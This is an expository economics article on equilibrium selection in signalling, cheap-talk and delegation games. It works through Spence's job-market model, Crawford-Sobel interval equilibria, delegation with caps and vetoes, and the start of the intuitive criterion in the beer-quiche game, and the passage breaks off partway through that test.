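# Equilibrium selection in signalling, communication and delegation games: the D1 criterion and principal-optimal equilibria

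## What are signalling, communication and delegation games, and what is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium?

A signalling game is a two-player model in which one player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, would like to know. The sender moves first. The receiver sees that move, draws conclusions from it, and responds. For example, the sender could be a worker who decides how much schooling to get before meeting employers, or the owner of a private firm who decides what share of it to keep when selling stock to outside investors. Economists have used the model since the early 1970s, and it has spread to finance, political science and biology.

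The sender's best move depends on what the receiver would conclude from each possible move and how the receiver would then respond. The sender never makes some of these moves in equilibrium, so the receiver cannot learn from experience what they mean. The usual solution concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, places few restrictions on what the receiver concludes from such moves, so it often allows many outcomes. Theorists have narrowed the set of outcomes either by further restricting what the receiver may believe (the D1 criterion is the best-known strong restriction) or by studying the equilibrium that is best for one of the players.

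### The parts of the game

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the basic game as a sequence of moves. Chance draws the sender's type t from a set T, with prior probabilities π(t) that both players know. The sender learns t and sends a message m from a set M. The receiver sees m but not t, and takes an action a from a set A. The game then ends, with payoff u(t, m, a) to the sender and v(t, m, a) to the receiver. A type can be any private information, such as a worker's ability, the value of a firm or the state of a market.

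The sender's strategy gives the probability σ(m|t) that type t sends message m. The receiver's strategy gives the probability α(a|m) of taking action a after message m, for every m in M, including messages that no type sends. A message is on-path if at least one type sends it with positive probability, and off-path otherwise. The outcome of an equilibrium is the joint distribution of types, messages and actions it produces, so two equilibria that differ only in the response to an off-path message have the same outcome.

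### Costly signals, free messages and delegated choices

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, separates games in which the sender's message itself affects payoffs, as going to college does, from cheap talk, in which it does not. Schooling takes time and money however an employer interprets it, whereas advice is free to give and binds no one, so it can affect payoffs only through the receiver's response. In both settings the principal, the player whose decision is under study, is usually the receiver, such as the employer who sets a wage or the decision-maker who listens to an adviser.

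In a delegation game, the principal moves before the informed player and grants some authority. The principal might let an agent choose any budget up to a ceiling, or let the agent make a proposal that the principal can veto. If the agent's choice is final, the principal doesn't need to infer anything from it, so beliefs play no part. Beliefs matter when the principal has a veto, because the proposal then works as a message from which the principal must infer what sort of agent would make it.

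The principal can also be the informed party. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) discusses Roger Myerson's 1983 model, in which the principal privately learns her type and then chooses the mechanism that governs communication among all the players. The other players may infer something about her type from the mechanism she chooses, so the principal is the sender.

Delegation depends on commitment, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when one would gain by breaking it. A small example shows how valuable this can be. A head office must fund a division that needs either 0 or 1 (in millions), with equal probability, and only the division's manager knows which. The office's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the need. The manager's ideal budget is 0.6 more than the need, and the manager's loss is the square of the difference between the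 actual budget and this ideal.

Suppose first that the office cannot commit. If it believed the manager's reports, it would pay the reported need, 0 or 1. But a manager who needs nothing wants 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, and so would report a need of 1. This manager would not report honestly even some of the time, because any positive budget up to 1 is better for them than 0. The office therefore learns nothing, pays 1/2, and has an expected loss of 1/4.

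Now suppose the office commits to a menu of two budgets, 0.1 and 1.1. The manager who needs nothing is indifferent between them and takes 0.1 if ties are broken in the office's favour. The manager who needs 1 takes 1.1. Each budget is 0.1 more than the manager needs, so the office's loss is 0.01. The menu works only because the office cannot revise it. Once the manager has picked 1.1, the office knows that the need is 1 and would rather pay 1. If the manager expected that revision, the choice would again be between 0 and 1, and the menu would no longer work.

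Commitment can also help a sender. In an example of Watson's, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The receiver's payoff from action 0 is 0, and the payoff from action 1 is 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants action 1 in both states. If the sender saw the state and could only talk, the receiver would always take action 0. The sender would pick whatever message made action 1 most likely in either state, and at even odds action 1 gives the receiver −1/2 on average. Suppose instead that the sender, without knowing the state, chooses an experiment whose result the receiver will see. The best experiment always gives result 1 in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0. Result 1 then raises the probability of state 1 to 2/3, just enough to make the receiver willing to take action 1, so the receiver takes action 1 with probability 3/4.

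### The main example: a job market with two types

The later sections use an example from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A worker's productivity t is 1 or 2. A share p of workers have productivity 1 (the low type) and the rest have productivity 2 (the high type). The worker chooses an amount of education m, which costs m/t, or m for the low type and m/2 for the high type. Education doesn't affect productivity and can only serve to separate the types, which is possible because it costs the high type less. Spence calls this negative relation between cost and ability the critical assumption, because without it every worker would respond to a given wage schedule in the same way.

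The employer sees m and pays a wage equal to expected productivity. If the employer assigns probability b to the low type after seeing m, the wage is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 2, or 2 − b. The worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

Theorists justify the wage rule in different ways. Spence assumes a risk-neutral employer who pays what a worker with that education is worth on average. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) describe a version by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps in which two firms bid for the worker, which pushes the wage up to expected productivity. Wolitzky gets the same rule from a single receiver whose loss is the square of the difference between wage and productivity. The worker faces the same game in all three versions, but the employer's ranking of equilibria differs, because competing firms expect zero profit in every equilibrium while Wolitzky's receiver strictly gains from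 learning the worker's type.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) for games in general are a contested matter, but for signalling games there is a standard one. It consists of a strategy σ for the sender, a strategy α for the receiver, and a belief μ(t|m) for the receiver after every message, such that:

1. **The sender's messages are optimal.** If σ(m|t) > 0, then m maximises type t's expected payoff, Σₐ α(a|m) u(t, m, a), over all messages in M.
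2. **The receiver's responses are optimal given beliefs.** For every m in M, if α(a|m) > 0, then a maximises Σₜ μ(t|m) v(t, m, a) over all actions in A.
3. **Beliefs follow Bayes' rule where it applies.** If some type sends m with positive probability, then μ(t|m) = π(t)σ(m|t) / Σₛ π(s)σ(m|s), where s runs over all types.

For an off-path message the denominator in the third condition is zero. The formula gives no answer, and any belief is admissible.

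The second condition still applies after messages that nobody sends. PBE is stricter in this respect than Nash equilibrium, which requires optimal responses only to messages that somebody sends. Suppose that p = 1/2 and every worker gets one unit of education because the employer pays 1.5 for exactly that amount and nothing for any other. The low type ends up with 0.5 and the high type with 1, and neither gains by switching to a wage of zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the employer never has to carry out the threat to pay nothing. It is not a PBE, because every worker produces at least 1, so no belief justifies a wage below 1, and the low type would do better to skip education.

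Some equilibria are named for how much they reveal about the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver's belief after seeing it is the prior. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type. In a semi-separating equilibrium, the message reveals something about the type but not everything. In a babbling equilibrium, a term used mostly for cheap talk, the sender's message does not depend on the type and the receiver's response does not depend on the message. A pooling equilibrium need not be babbling, since an employer who sees the same diploma from every worker may still be willing to pay less to anyone without it.

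### Checking one pooling equilibrium

Suppose p is still 1/2 and both types choose m = 1/4. The employer pays 1.5 at that level and 1 at every other, because the employer believes that anyone who deviates from 1/4 is certainly the low type.

Bayes' rule determines the employer's belief only after m = 1/4. Both types choose this level with probability 1, so the employer must put probability (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2 on the low type. Given the employer's beliefs, the correct wage is 1.5 at m = 1/4 and 1 at every other level. The low type then gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and the high type gets 1.5 − 0.125 = 1.375. Since every other level brings a wage of 1, the best deviation is to no education, which gives either type a payoff of 1. Neither type gains by deviating, so the profile is a PBE.

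Certainty that a deviator is the low type is more than the equilibrium needs. At another level m, the low type stays put if 2 − b − m is at most 1.25, and the high type if 2 − b − m/2 is at most 1.375. Solving for b gives the least suspicion that will hold both types in place:

| Education seen | Probability of low type under Bayes' rule | Least probability of low type that deters both |
|---|---|---|
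| 0 | not determined | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | (on-path) |
| 1/2 | not determined | 3/8 |
| 1 | not determined | 1/8 |
| 5/4 or more | not determined | 0 |

At zero education, the employer must believe the worker is the high type with probability below the prior of 1/2. If the belief stayed at 1/2, the wage would be 1.5 with or without schooling, and both types would choose no schooling. The employer must also have some doubt at m = 1, though a little is enough. An employer certain that the worker is the high type would pay 2, and the high type would switch to m = 1 for a payoff of 1.5.

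Other pooling levels pass the same test if they are low enough. With the most pessimistic off-path beliefs, the low type is more tempted to drop out than the high type, and stays if 2 − p − m ≥ 1, that is, if m ≤ 1 − p. Lecture notes from Ohio State University derive the same bound for any two productivity levels.

Spence wrote before game theorists had settled on this definition, and thought of equilibrium as a loop. Employers set wages based on their beliefs, workers respond to the wages, and the resulting hires either confirm the beliefs or contradict them. Employers get no data about education levels that no worker chooses, so Spence considered their beliefs about those levels confirmed in "a somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense". Later work on refinements mostly disputes that this sense is acceptable.

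### Why sequential equilibrium gives the same answer

The leading candidate for a stricter concept that might restrict these beliefs is sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Under the definition in *14.126 Game Theory* (Manea 2010), players must respond optimally everywhere, as in PBE, and their beliefs must also be consistent. Beliefs are consistent if there is a sequence of strategies, each putting positive probability on every move, that converges to the equilibrium strategies and whose Bayesian beliefs converge to the equilibrium beliefs. In effect, the receiver treats an unexpected move as a mistake, or tremble, and works out who was likely to have made it.

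In a signalling game this restricts nothing, because different types may tremble at different rates. MIT's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* shows how to obtain an extreme belief by letting one type tremble with probability ε and the other with the much smaller probability ε². If the low type in the job market is the one that trembles to zero education with probability ε, the employer's belief that the worker is the low type is pε / (pε + (1 − p)ε²), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. Trembles of similar size give intermediate beliefs. With p = 1/2, for example, trembles of 3ε and ε give the 3/4 in the first row of the table.

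The same recipe works for any off-path belief in a finite signalling game. If each type t sends the off-path message m with probability εμ(t|m)/π(t) + ε², Bayes' rule gives the belief (μ(t|m) + επ(t)) / (1 + ε), which converges to the chosen belief μ(t|m) as ε → 0. Every PBE of a finite signalling game is therefore a sequential equilibrium, and the converse is immediate.

This depends on the deviating player knowing the type. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, give an example where that condition fails. Three firms, A, B and C, decide whether to invest, and each investor earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2. A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. Suppose B unexpectedly doesn't invest. Under sequential equilibrium, A's and B's trembles are independent, so C still believes that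 A invested, and invests for a profit of 1/2. Under the version of PBE that Merotto and Wolitzky propose, C may suspect that a common shock stopped both A and B from investing, and so not invest.

Watson's experiment example has the same feature. Under the weakest form of PBE, which places no restrictions on off-path beliefs, the sender may choose a fully revealing experiment because the receiver would treat any switch to the more favourable experiment as proof of state 0. The receiver would believe this even though the sender doesn't know the state. Sequential equilibrium excludes this in a finite version of the game.

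A worker choosing education knows their own type, so the employer may hold any belief about that type after an unexpected choice. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, therefore define sequential equilibrium for signalling games by the same three conditions as PBE. They note that consistency does not restrict beliefs after a signal that no type sends, and that many qualitatively different equilibria exist as a result.

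## Why do these games have so many equilibria?

The job-market game has a continuum of equilibria because the employer may believe anything about a worker with an unexpected amount of education. Cheap-talk games also have several equilibria, but unexpected messages don't cause them. A principal who can commit to a delegation rule mostly avoids multiple equilibria, but they return if the principal keeps a veto over the agent's proposals.

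### Costly signals

In a separating equilibrium of the job-market game, the employer recognises the low type and pays 1. No belief can justify a lower wage, so the low type has nothing to lose by giving up education, and chooses m = 0. Let the high type choose some level s and earn 2. Neither type may gain by copying the other:

- The low type stays at zero if 1 ≥ 2 − s, so s must be at least 1.
- The high type stays at s if 2 − s/2 ≥ 1, so s can be at most 2.

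Every s from 1 to 2 meets both conditions. Spence used a cutoff to set the employer's beliefs about all the other levels. The employer is certain that a worker with less education than s is the low type, and that a worker with s or more is the high type. A worker who stops short of s earns 1 regardless, so might as well get no education. A worker who goes past s pays for schooling that doesn't raise the wage. So there are infinitely many separating equilibria, and in each the employer predicts every worker's productivity perfectly.

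The low type gets 1 in all of these equilibria. The high type gets 2 − s/2, which falls from 1.5 at s = 1 to 1 at s = 2. Education beyond s = 1 is wasted, since the employer can already tell the types apart at that level. Theorists call the equilibrium at s = 1 the least-cost separating equilibrium, or the Riley outcome, after the economist John Riley.

In an equilibrium where the high type chooses s = 1.5, that worker's payoff is 1.25. Cutting back to 1.2 would yield 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 if the employer still paid the top wage. The equilibrium therefore requires the employer to put a probability of at least 0.15 on the low type after seeing 1.2. But a low type who chose 1.2 would get at most 0.8, less than the 1 available without schooling. PBE still allows the employer to hold this belief, and doubts about such beliefs motivate D1 and related criteria.

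Pooling equilibria form a second continuum, since both types can pool at any education level from 0 to 1 − p. Above that, low types would rather get no education and accept a lower wage. The range widens as low types become rarer, because the pooled wage of 2 − p rises and workers will accept more education to earn it. If a tenth of workers are low types, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0.9 units of education and earns 1.9.

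Spence pointed out that pooling at a positive level of education doesn't require education to be cheaper for the high type. If a unit of education cost both types 1, the low type's condition would apply to everyone and the same pooling levels would remain equilibria. A diploma requirement could therefore persist in a market where diplomas could never separate the types. This requires only that employers expect low productivity from anyone without a diploma and that everyone gets one, so the expectation is never tested.

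Pooling at zero education doesn't require such pessimistic beliefs. In one of Spence's versions, the employer keeps its prior belief about a worker's type up to some high level of education and is certain that anyone beyond it is the high type. If that level is at least 2p, going beyond it isn't worth the cost to the high type, so everyone stays at zero. Different beliefs can therefore support the same outcome, and counting systems of beliefs would exaggerate how much the theory leaves open. Multiplicity is still a problem because outcomes also differ across equilibria.

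Between the highest pooling level, 1 − p, and the lowest separating level, 1, there is a gap, which semi-separating equilibria fill. All high types choose some level m in the gap. Low types choose it with probability q and otherwise get no education. A low type randomises only if both options pay 1, so the wage at m must be 1 + m. The employer pays that wage only when the probability of the low type at m is 1 − m, and Bayes' rule gives this probability if

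q = (1 − m)(1 − p) / (pm).

If p = 1/2 and m = 3/4, low types choose education level 3/4 a third of the time. They make up a quarter of the workers at that level, so the wage there is 1.75. A low type who gets the education keeps 1.75 − 0.75 = 1, the same as one who doesn't.

With p = 1/2, the three families join up, and the high type's education can be anything from 0 to 2:

| High type's education | What the low type does | Low type's payoff | High type's payoff |
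|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | chooses the same level | falls from 1.5 to 1 | falls from 1.5 to 1.25 |
| 1/2 to 1 | chooses the same level with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | rises from 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | gets no education | 1 | falls from 1.5 to 1 |

This list is incomplete, because there are also equilibria in which the high type randomises. Sobel observes that, for a broad class of signalling games, equilibrium theory without refinements predicts little more than that the lowest type gets at least what it would get if the receiver knew its type, and that higher types never send lower signals than lower types do. In the job market, this means that a low-productivity worker gets a payoff of at least 1 and a high-productivity worker gets at least as much education as a low-productivity one, but we cannot predict whether anyone will go to college, even if we know the payoffs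 exactly.

It matters a great deal to the workers which of these equilibria they are in. If nobody signals, everyone earns 2 − p. A high type does better in a separating equilibrium only if 2 − s/2 > 2 − p, or s < 2p. Since s is at least 1, this is possible only when low types are the majority. At p = 1/2, no worker of either type prefers any of the separating equilibria to a market without signals. No single worker can change the equilibrium, though Spence mentions that a coalition might be able to.

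Spence also argued that having multiple equilibria can lead to unequal outcomes for men and women. Suppose that both groups have the same mix of productivities and education costs, and that the employer can see a worker's sex. The employer can hold separate beliefs about each group, so the groups can end up in different equilibria. In Spence's example, high-productivity men need 1.1 units of education to earn 2, while high-productivity women need 1.9. After education costs, the men are left with 1.45 and the women with 1.05. Spence did not assume that employers were prejudiced. The difference persists because each year's hires confirm the employer's beliefs about both groups.

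With more types, separating equilibria can vary in more dimensions. If a third type has productivity 3 and education cost m/3, and the types separate at 0, s₂ and s₃, the same comparisons as before require s₂ to lie between 1 and 2. The middle type must not gain by imitating the top type, which requires s₃ − s₂ ≥ 2, and the top type must not gain by imitating the middle type, which requires s₃ − s₂ ≤ 3. The separating equilibria therefore fill a two-dimensional region. Any schooling the middle type gets above the minimum of 1 also raises the top type's minimum, because s₃ must be at least s₂ + 2.

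### Cheap talk

If education were free, it could not separate these workers. Every worker wants the highest wage on offer and would choose whatever level of education earned it, so all workers would earn the same in equilibrium. Sobel concludes more generally that free messages can carry information only if different types want different responses from the receiver.

In a cheap-talk game, the sender's words may carry no information. Suppose the sender picks words at random, regardless of what they know. The receiver learns nothing from the words and does best to act on the prior. Since the receiver's action doesn't depend on the words, the sender has no reason to choose them more carefully. This babbling equilibrium exists in any cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium, even if the two players want exactly the same thing. Neither player can end it alone, because the receiver would ignore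 an honest message and would learn nothing by listening to random ones.

The standard model of informative talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The state, which only the sender knows, is a number between 0 and 1. Both players want a higher action when the state is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. For example, the state might be the right amount to spend on a public project, and the sender might be an adviser who leans towards spending. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state.

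The version with a uniform state and quadratic losses can be worked out by hand. Every state t from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the receiver takes action a, the receiver loses (a − t)² and the sender loses (a − t − b)², where b > 0 is the sender's bias. The sender's ideal action is therefore t + b. (In the job market, b stood for the employer's belief; from here on it is the bias.)

Full honesty is impossible in equilibrium, because if the receiver took every report at face value, a sender with b = 0.05 who saw 0.30 would report 0.35. Vague statements can be part of an equilibrium because the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender. To find which vague statements meet this condition, let the intervals have boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1.

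1. A receiver who learns only that the state lies between t₍ᵢ₋₁₎ and tᵢ takes the average of the two, the midpoint of the interval.
2. A sender whose state is exactly at a boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side. Otherwise senders just next to the boundary would report the wrong interval. The ideal action tᵢ + b must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, so tᵢ + b = (t₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + 2tᵢ + t₍ᵢ₊₁₎)/4.
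3. Rearranging gives t₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − t₍ᵢ₋₁₎) + 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.
4. The N lengths must add up to 1, which makes the first interval 1/N − 2b(N − 1) long. This is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The last inequality limits how much the sender can convey. With b = 0.05 it requires N(N − 1) < 10, so N can be 1, 2 or 3. The intervals get wider as the state rises because the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does. A claim that the state is high has to be coarse, so that it leads to an action too high for a sender in a low state to want.

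An interval of length w adds w³/12 to the receiver's expected loss. The state falls in the interval with probability w, and its average squared distance from the midpoint is then w²/12.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733 | 0.016 |

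In the equilibrium with two intervals, suppose the sender sees 0.35 and wants an action of 0.40. Reporting the lower interval leads to an action of 0.2, and reporting the upper one leads to 0.7. The first is 0.2 away from what the sender wants and the second is 0.3 away, so the sender tells the truth despite the bias.

The sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b², or 0.0025, in every row. Before the state is known, both players therefore rank the equilibria in the same way and want as many intervals as possible. Once the sender learns the state, she may rank them differently. For example, a sender who observes a state of 0.45 wants an action of 0.50. Babbling produces that action, while both informative equilibria miss it by 0.2.

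Crawford and Sobel's general theorem has the same form as the example. There is a maximum number of intervals an equilibrium can have, and at least one equilibrium exists for each number up to that maximum. The theorem is true, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, gave a counterexample to them and corrected the proof.

There are more equilibria when the players' interests are more closely aligned. If b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. At b = 0.01, an equilibrium can have up to seven intervals. The receiver's loss with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is about 0.003 for seven intervals and 0.083 for babbling, whatever the value of b. Closer alignment therefore increases how much the receiver loses if the players babble instead of playing the most informative equilibrium.

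The beliefs that support bad equilibria in communication games arise differently from those in the job market. An employer who sees an unexpected 1.2 units of education has no data about such workers, so the employer can suspect them of low ability, which supports the equilibrium. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver may have heard every word in the language many times. Because the sender chooses words at random, regardless of what the sender knows, Bayes' rule gives the prior as the correct belief after each word.

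Sobel shows that this holds for every cheap-talk equilibrium. Suppose that nobody sends message m′ in some equilibrium. Let the receiver respond to m′ exactly as to some message m that is in use, and let the types who used to send m choose between m and m′ by tossing a coin. Nobody's payoff changes, the receiver's beliefs after both messages are correct, and m′ is no longer off-path. Repeating this step removes every off-path message without changing how actions depend on states. A refinement that only restricts beliefs after off-path messages therefore cannot rule out any of these outcomes, and selecting among them requires a different kind of argument.

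This model has many equilibria because a message has no meaning apart from how the players use it. "The project needs a lot of money" may mean that the state is above 0.4, that it is above 0.467, or nothing at all. Each usage is stable once both players expect it.

Beliefs also pose no problem when the sender gets a second move. In *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (2020), the receiver hears the sender's message and proposes a decision, which the sender can refuse. The paper uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out. It notes that PBE would impose no further restrictions, because there are always beliefs that justify the receiver's choices. An uninformative equilibrium also exists whenever the receiver's payoff from a refusal is finite, although the sender may refuse the proposal in that equilibrium.

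### Delegation with commitment

According to lecture notes from MIT, cheap talk differs from delegation in that the receiver cannot commit to a rule that turns messages into actions. Bengt Holmström began the study of delegation in the late 1970s. In that literature, the principal gives the agent discretion because the agent's information is valuable, and limits that discretion because their preferences differ (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021, *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*).

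If the receiver, now the principal, delegates the decision to the agent, with the same uniform state and bias of 0.05, the agent sees t and picks t + 0.05. The principal loses 0.05² = 0.0025 in every state, less than a sixth of the loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The equilibrium is also unique, because the agent has one best action in each state.

The principal can do slightly better by capping the action at some level c. Agents whose state is above c − b want to exceed the cap, so they choose c. The best cap equals the average state among these agents, (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b, or 0.95. For states up to 0.9, the agent still picks t + 0.05 and the principal still loses 0.0025. For states between 0.9 and 1, the action is 0.95 and the loss averages about 0.0008. The principal's expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.0008, or about 0.0023.

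The gain from the cap is small, but the cap matters more when the bias is larger. The optimal cap falls as b rises, which fits what Kartik and colleagues call the Ally Principle, that a better-aligned agent gets more discretion. Holmström established this principle under fairly general conditions for rules that let the agent choose from an interval. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that such intervals are optimal for the principal, even among rules that involve lotteries, if losses are quadratic, the bias is constant and the prior meets a regularity condition.

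These rules, like the head office's menu, work only if the principal cannot revise the agent's choice afterwards. If the principal could, the players would be back in the cheap-talk game, where the expected loss is 0.016 at best and 0.083 at worst.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein found that a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform example, the principal's expected loss is b² under full delegation and 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 under communication with N intervals. For N ≥ 2 the second term alone is at least b², so delegation beats even the most informative equilibrium whenever communication can convey any information. When b is at least 1/4, only the babbling equilibrium remains, with a loss of 1/12. Full delegation is still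 better until b² reaches 1/12, when b is about 0.29. Above that, the principal does better to decide alone than to let the agent choose freely.

A principal who can impose a cap does not have to switch so soon. With the best cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3, which stays below 1/12 until b = 1/2. At that point the cap is 1/2 and the agent has no discretion.

At least in this example, Dessein's comparison doesn't depend on an optimistic choice of equilibrium. Delegation outperforms the best outcome that communication can produce, and outperforms babbling by a much wider margin.

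In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), how communication compares with delegation depends on which equilibrium is played. The principal and agent both want the action that fits the state, but they start with different beliefs about which state is likely, and the agent must bear a cost to find out more. If the agent only makes a recommendation, there is an equilibrium in which the principal always follows it, and the outcome is the same as under delegation. There is also an equilibrium in which the agent investigates nothing and recommends at random, and the principal ignores the advice. Delegation has the advantage that its equilibrium is unique, so the players cannot miscoordinate. Ilinov and colleagues add that communication might also have equilibria that the principal prefers to delegation, but they leave open whether any exist in their model.

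Some settings fall between free talk and full commitment. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compare direct negotiation with mediation and arbitration by a neutral third party. A mediator hears from the informed side and makes a non-binding recommendation. Under arbitration, both sides agree in advance to follow the recommendation. Both mediators and arbitrators should filter the information, but only mediators should also add noise. Direct negotiation does as well as mediation only when the conflict between the two sides is small.

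Even when the principal commits to a menu, the outcome may not be settled, because an agent who is indifferent between two permitted actions may choose either. The choice may matter a great deal to the principal. In the head-office example, a manager who needed nothing was indifferent between the two budgets on the menu, 0.1 and 1.1. If that manager took 1.1, the office's expected loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.61. Raising the upper budget to 1.11 removes the tie, and the expected loss is then about 0.011 regardless of how managers break ties.

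Uniqueness doesn't require a simple rule either. He and his colleagues study a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and wants to limit the worst expected loss in any state. The best rule they find offers a default action, forbids the actions just above it, and then allows an interval whose limits the principal draws at random. The agent's choice is still easy, because the agent sees which actions are permitted and takes the one closest to its ideal.

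Some models keep an uninformative equilibrium even when the principal can commit to a mechanism. In *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), every mechanism with full commitment also has a babbling equilibrium, which is a problem for anyone who judges mechanisms by their worst equilibrium.

### Delegation with a veto

Principals often make the final decision. In two examples from Kartik and colleagues, a search committee puts forward a candidate and the organisation decides whether to hire, and a real-estate agent recommends a house and the client decides whether to make an offer.

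A small game, constructed here for illustration, shows how a veto affects the set of equilibria. State 1 has probability 0.6 and state 2 has probability 0.4. The agent sees the state and proposes project A or B. The principal sees the proposal but not the state, and either accepts it or keeps the status quo. Project A fits state 1 and project B fits state 2.

| Result | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
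|---|---|---|
| Project that fits the state | 1 | 2 |
| Project that does not fit | −1 | 1 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |

The players agree on which project is better in each state. They disagree only about whether a bad project is better than none.

In one equilibrium, the agent always proposes the project that fits the state, and the principal accepts either proposal. The principal can infer state 1 from a proposal of A and state 2 from a proposal of B, so accepting is worth 1 in both cases. The agent gets 2 and would get only 1 by proposing the other project. The principal's expected payoff is 1, the highest possible in this game.

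In another equilibrium, the agent always proposes A, and the principal accepts A but would reject B. Since the agent proposes A in both states, the principal learns nothing from it and expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from accepting, which is better than the status quo. In state 1 the agent gets 2 and has no reason to change. In state 2 the agent prefers B, but the principal would reject it and the agent would get 0, so the agent proposes A and gets 1. Rejecting B is optimal if the principal, after seeing B, believes that state 2 has probability at most 1/2. This doesn't require a strained belief, since a principal who inferred nothing from B would still assign state 2 a probability of 0.4 and reject. Similarly, an agent whose client is known to consider only flats will show only flats, even when the agent knows of a house that would suit the client better.

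The third equilibrium is the worst. The agent always proposes B and the principal rejects everything. Under the prior, B is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the principal, so rejecting it is right. If the agent proposed A instead, the principal would reject that too, believing that state 1 has probability at most 1/2. The agent gets 0 whatever it proposes, so it gains nothing by deviating, and the principal also gets 0. This time the belief about A is odd, because the prior puts 0.6 on state 1 and the principal would accept A under the prior. To reject A, the principal must treat the proposal as evidence against the state that A fits.

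The same deadlock can arise with no off-path proposals. Suppose that the agent always proposes A in state 2, and in state 1 tosses a coin between A and B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 after A is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so A is more likely to be wrong than right. B is proposed only in state 1, where it is wrong. The principal therefore correctly rejects both. The agent gets 0 from either proposal, so he has no reason to change his strategy. The approval game combines the two sources of multiplicity, since the principal may hold a damaging belief about a proposal nobody makes, or the proposals that the agent does make may have a meaning that gives the principal no reason to approve them.

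If the principal could give up the veto in advance, the agent would choose the fitting project in both states and the principal would get 1 for certain. With the veto, the principal gets 1, 0.2 or 0, depending on the equilibrium. The veto has no benefit to offset this risk, because the agent in this game would never pick a project that the principal would want to stop, even without a veto. More biased agents would pick such projects, so a veto has some value against them. Even so, Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

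## How does the D1 criterion test an equilibrium?

Many equilibria of the job-market and approval games exist only because the receiver draws a convenient conclusion from a message that nobody sends. For example, the employer is suspicious of a worker with 1.2 units of education. The D1 criterion rules out such conclusions by requiring the receiver to compare how willing each type would be to send the unexpected message, and to dismiss any type that is less willing than another.

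D1 extends a simpler test, the intuitive criterion, which comes from Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*.

### The intuitive criterion and the beer-quiche game

In Cho and Kreps's beer-quiche game, the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1. The sender orders breakfast while the receiver watches, and the receiver then decides whether to start a fight. Surly senders like beer and wimpy senders like quiche. In the version that Manea (2016), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, uses, the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender and a fight costs 2. With 2 added throughout to avoid negative numbers, the sender's payoffs are:

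| Sender | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimpy | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimpy sender or for leaving a surly one alone, and 0 otherwise. So the receiver fights if the sender is more likely to be wimpy than surly.

If only wimpy senders ate quiche, the receiver would fight anyone who ate it, and a wimpy sender would do better with beer. Manea shows that both types order the same breakfast in every equilibrium, and that it can be beer or quiche. The receiver learns nothing from the order and does not fight, since nine senders in ten are surly. Both types keep to that breakfast only if the receiver would fight with probability at least 1/2 after seeing the other one. The receiver is willing to do so only if they believe that a sender who orders it is at least as likely to be wimpy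 as surly.

When everyone drinks beer, it is sensible to believe that someone who orders quiche is probably wimpy. A surly sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, while a wimpy sender gets 2 and could get 3. When everyone eats quiche, it makes no sense to believe that someone who orders beer is probably wimpy, because a wimpy sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer. Only a surly sender has any reason to order it. A receiver who works this out will not fight a beer drinker, so surly senders switch to beer and the quiche equilibrium fails.

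The general test has two steps. Fix an equilibrium in which type t gets u\*(t), and take an off-path message m.

1. Exclude every type whose equilibrium payoff exceeds the best payoff it could get from m.
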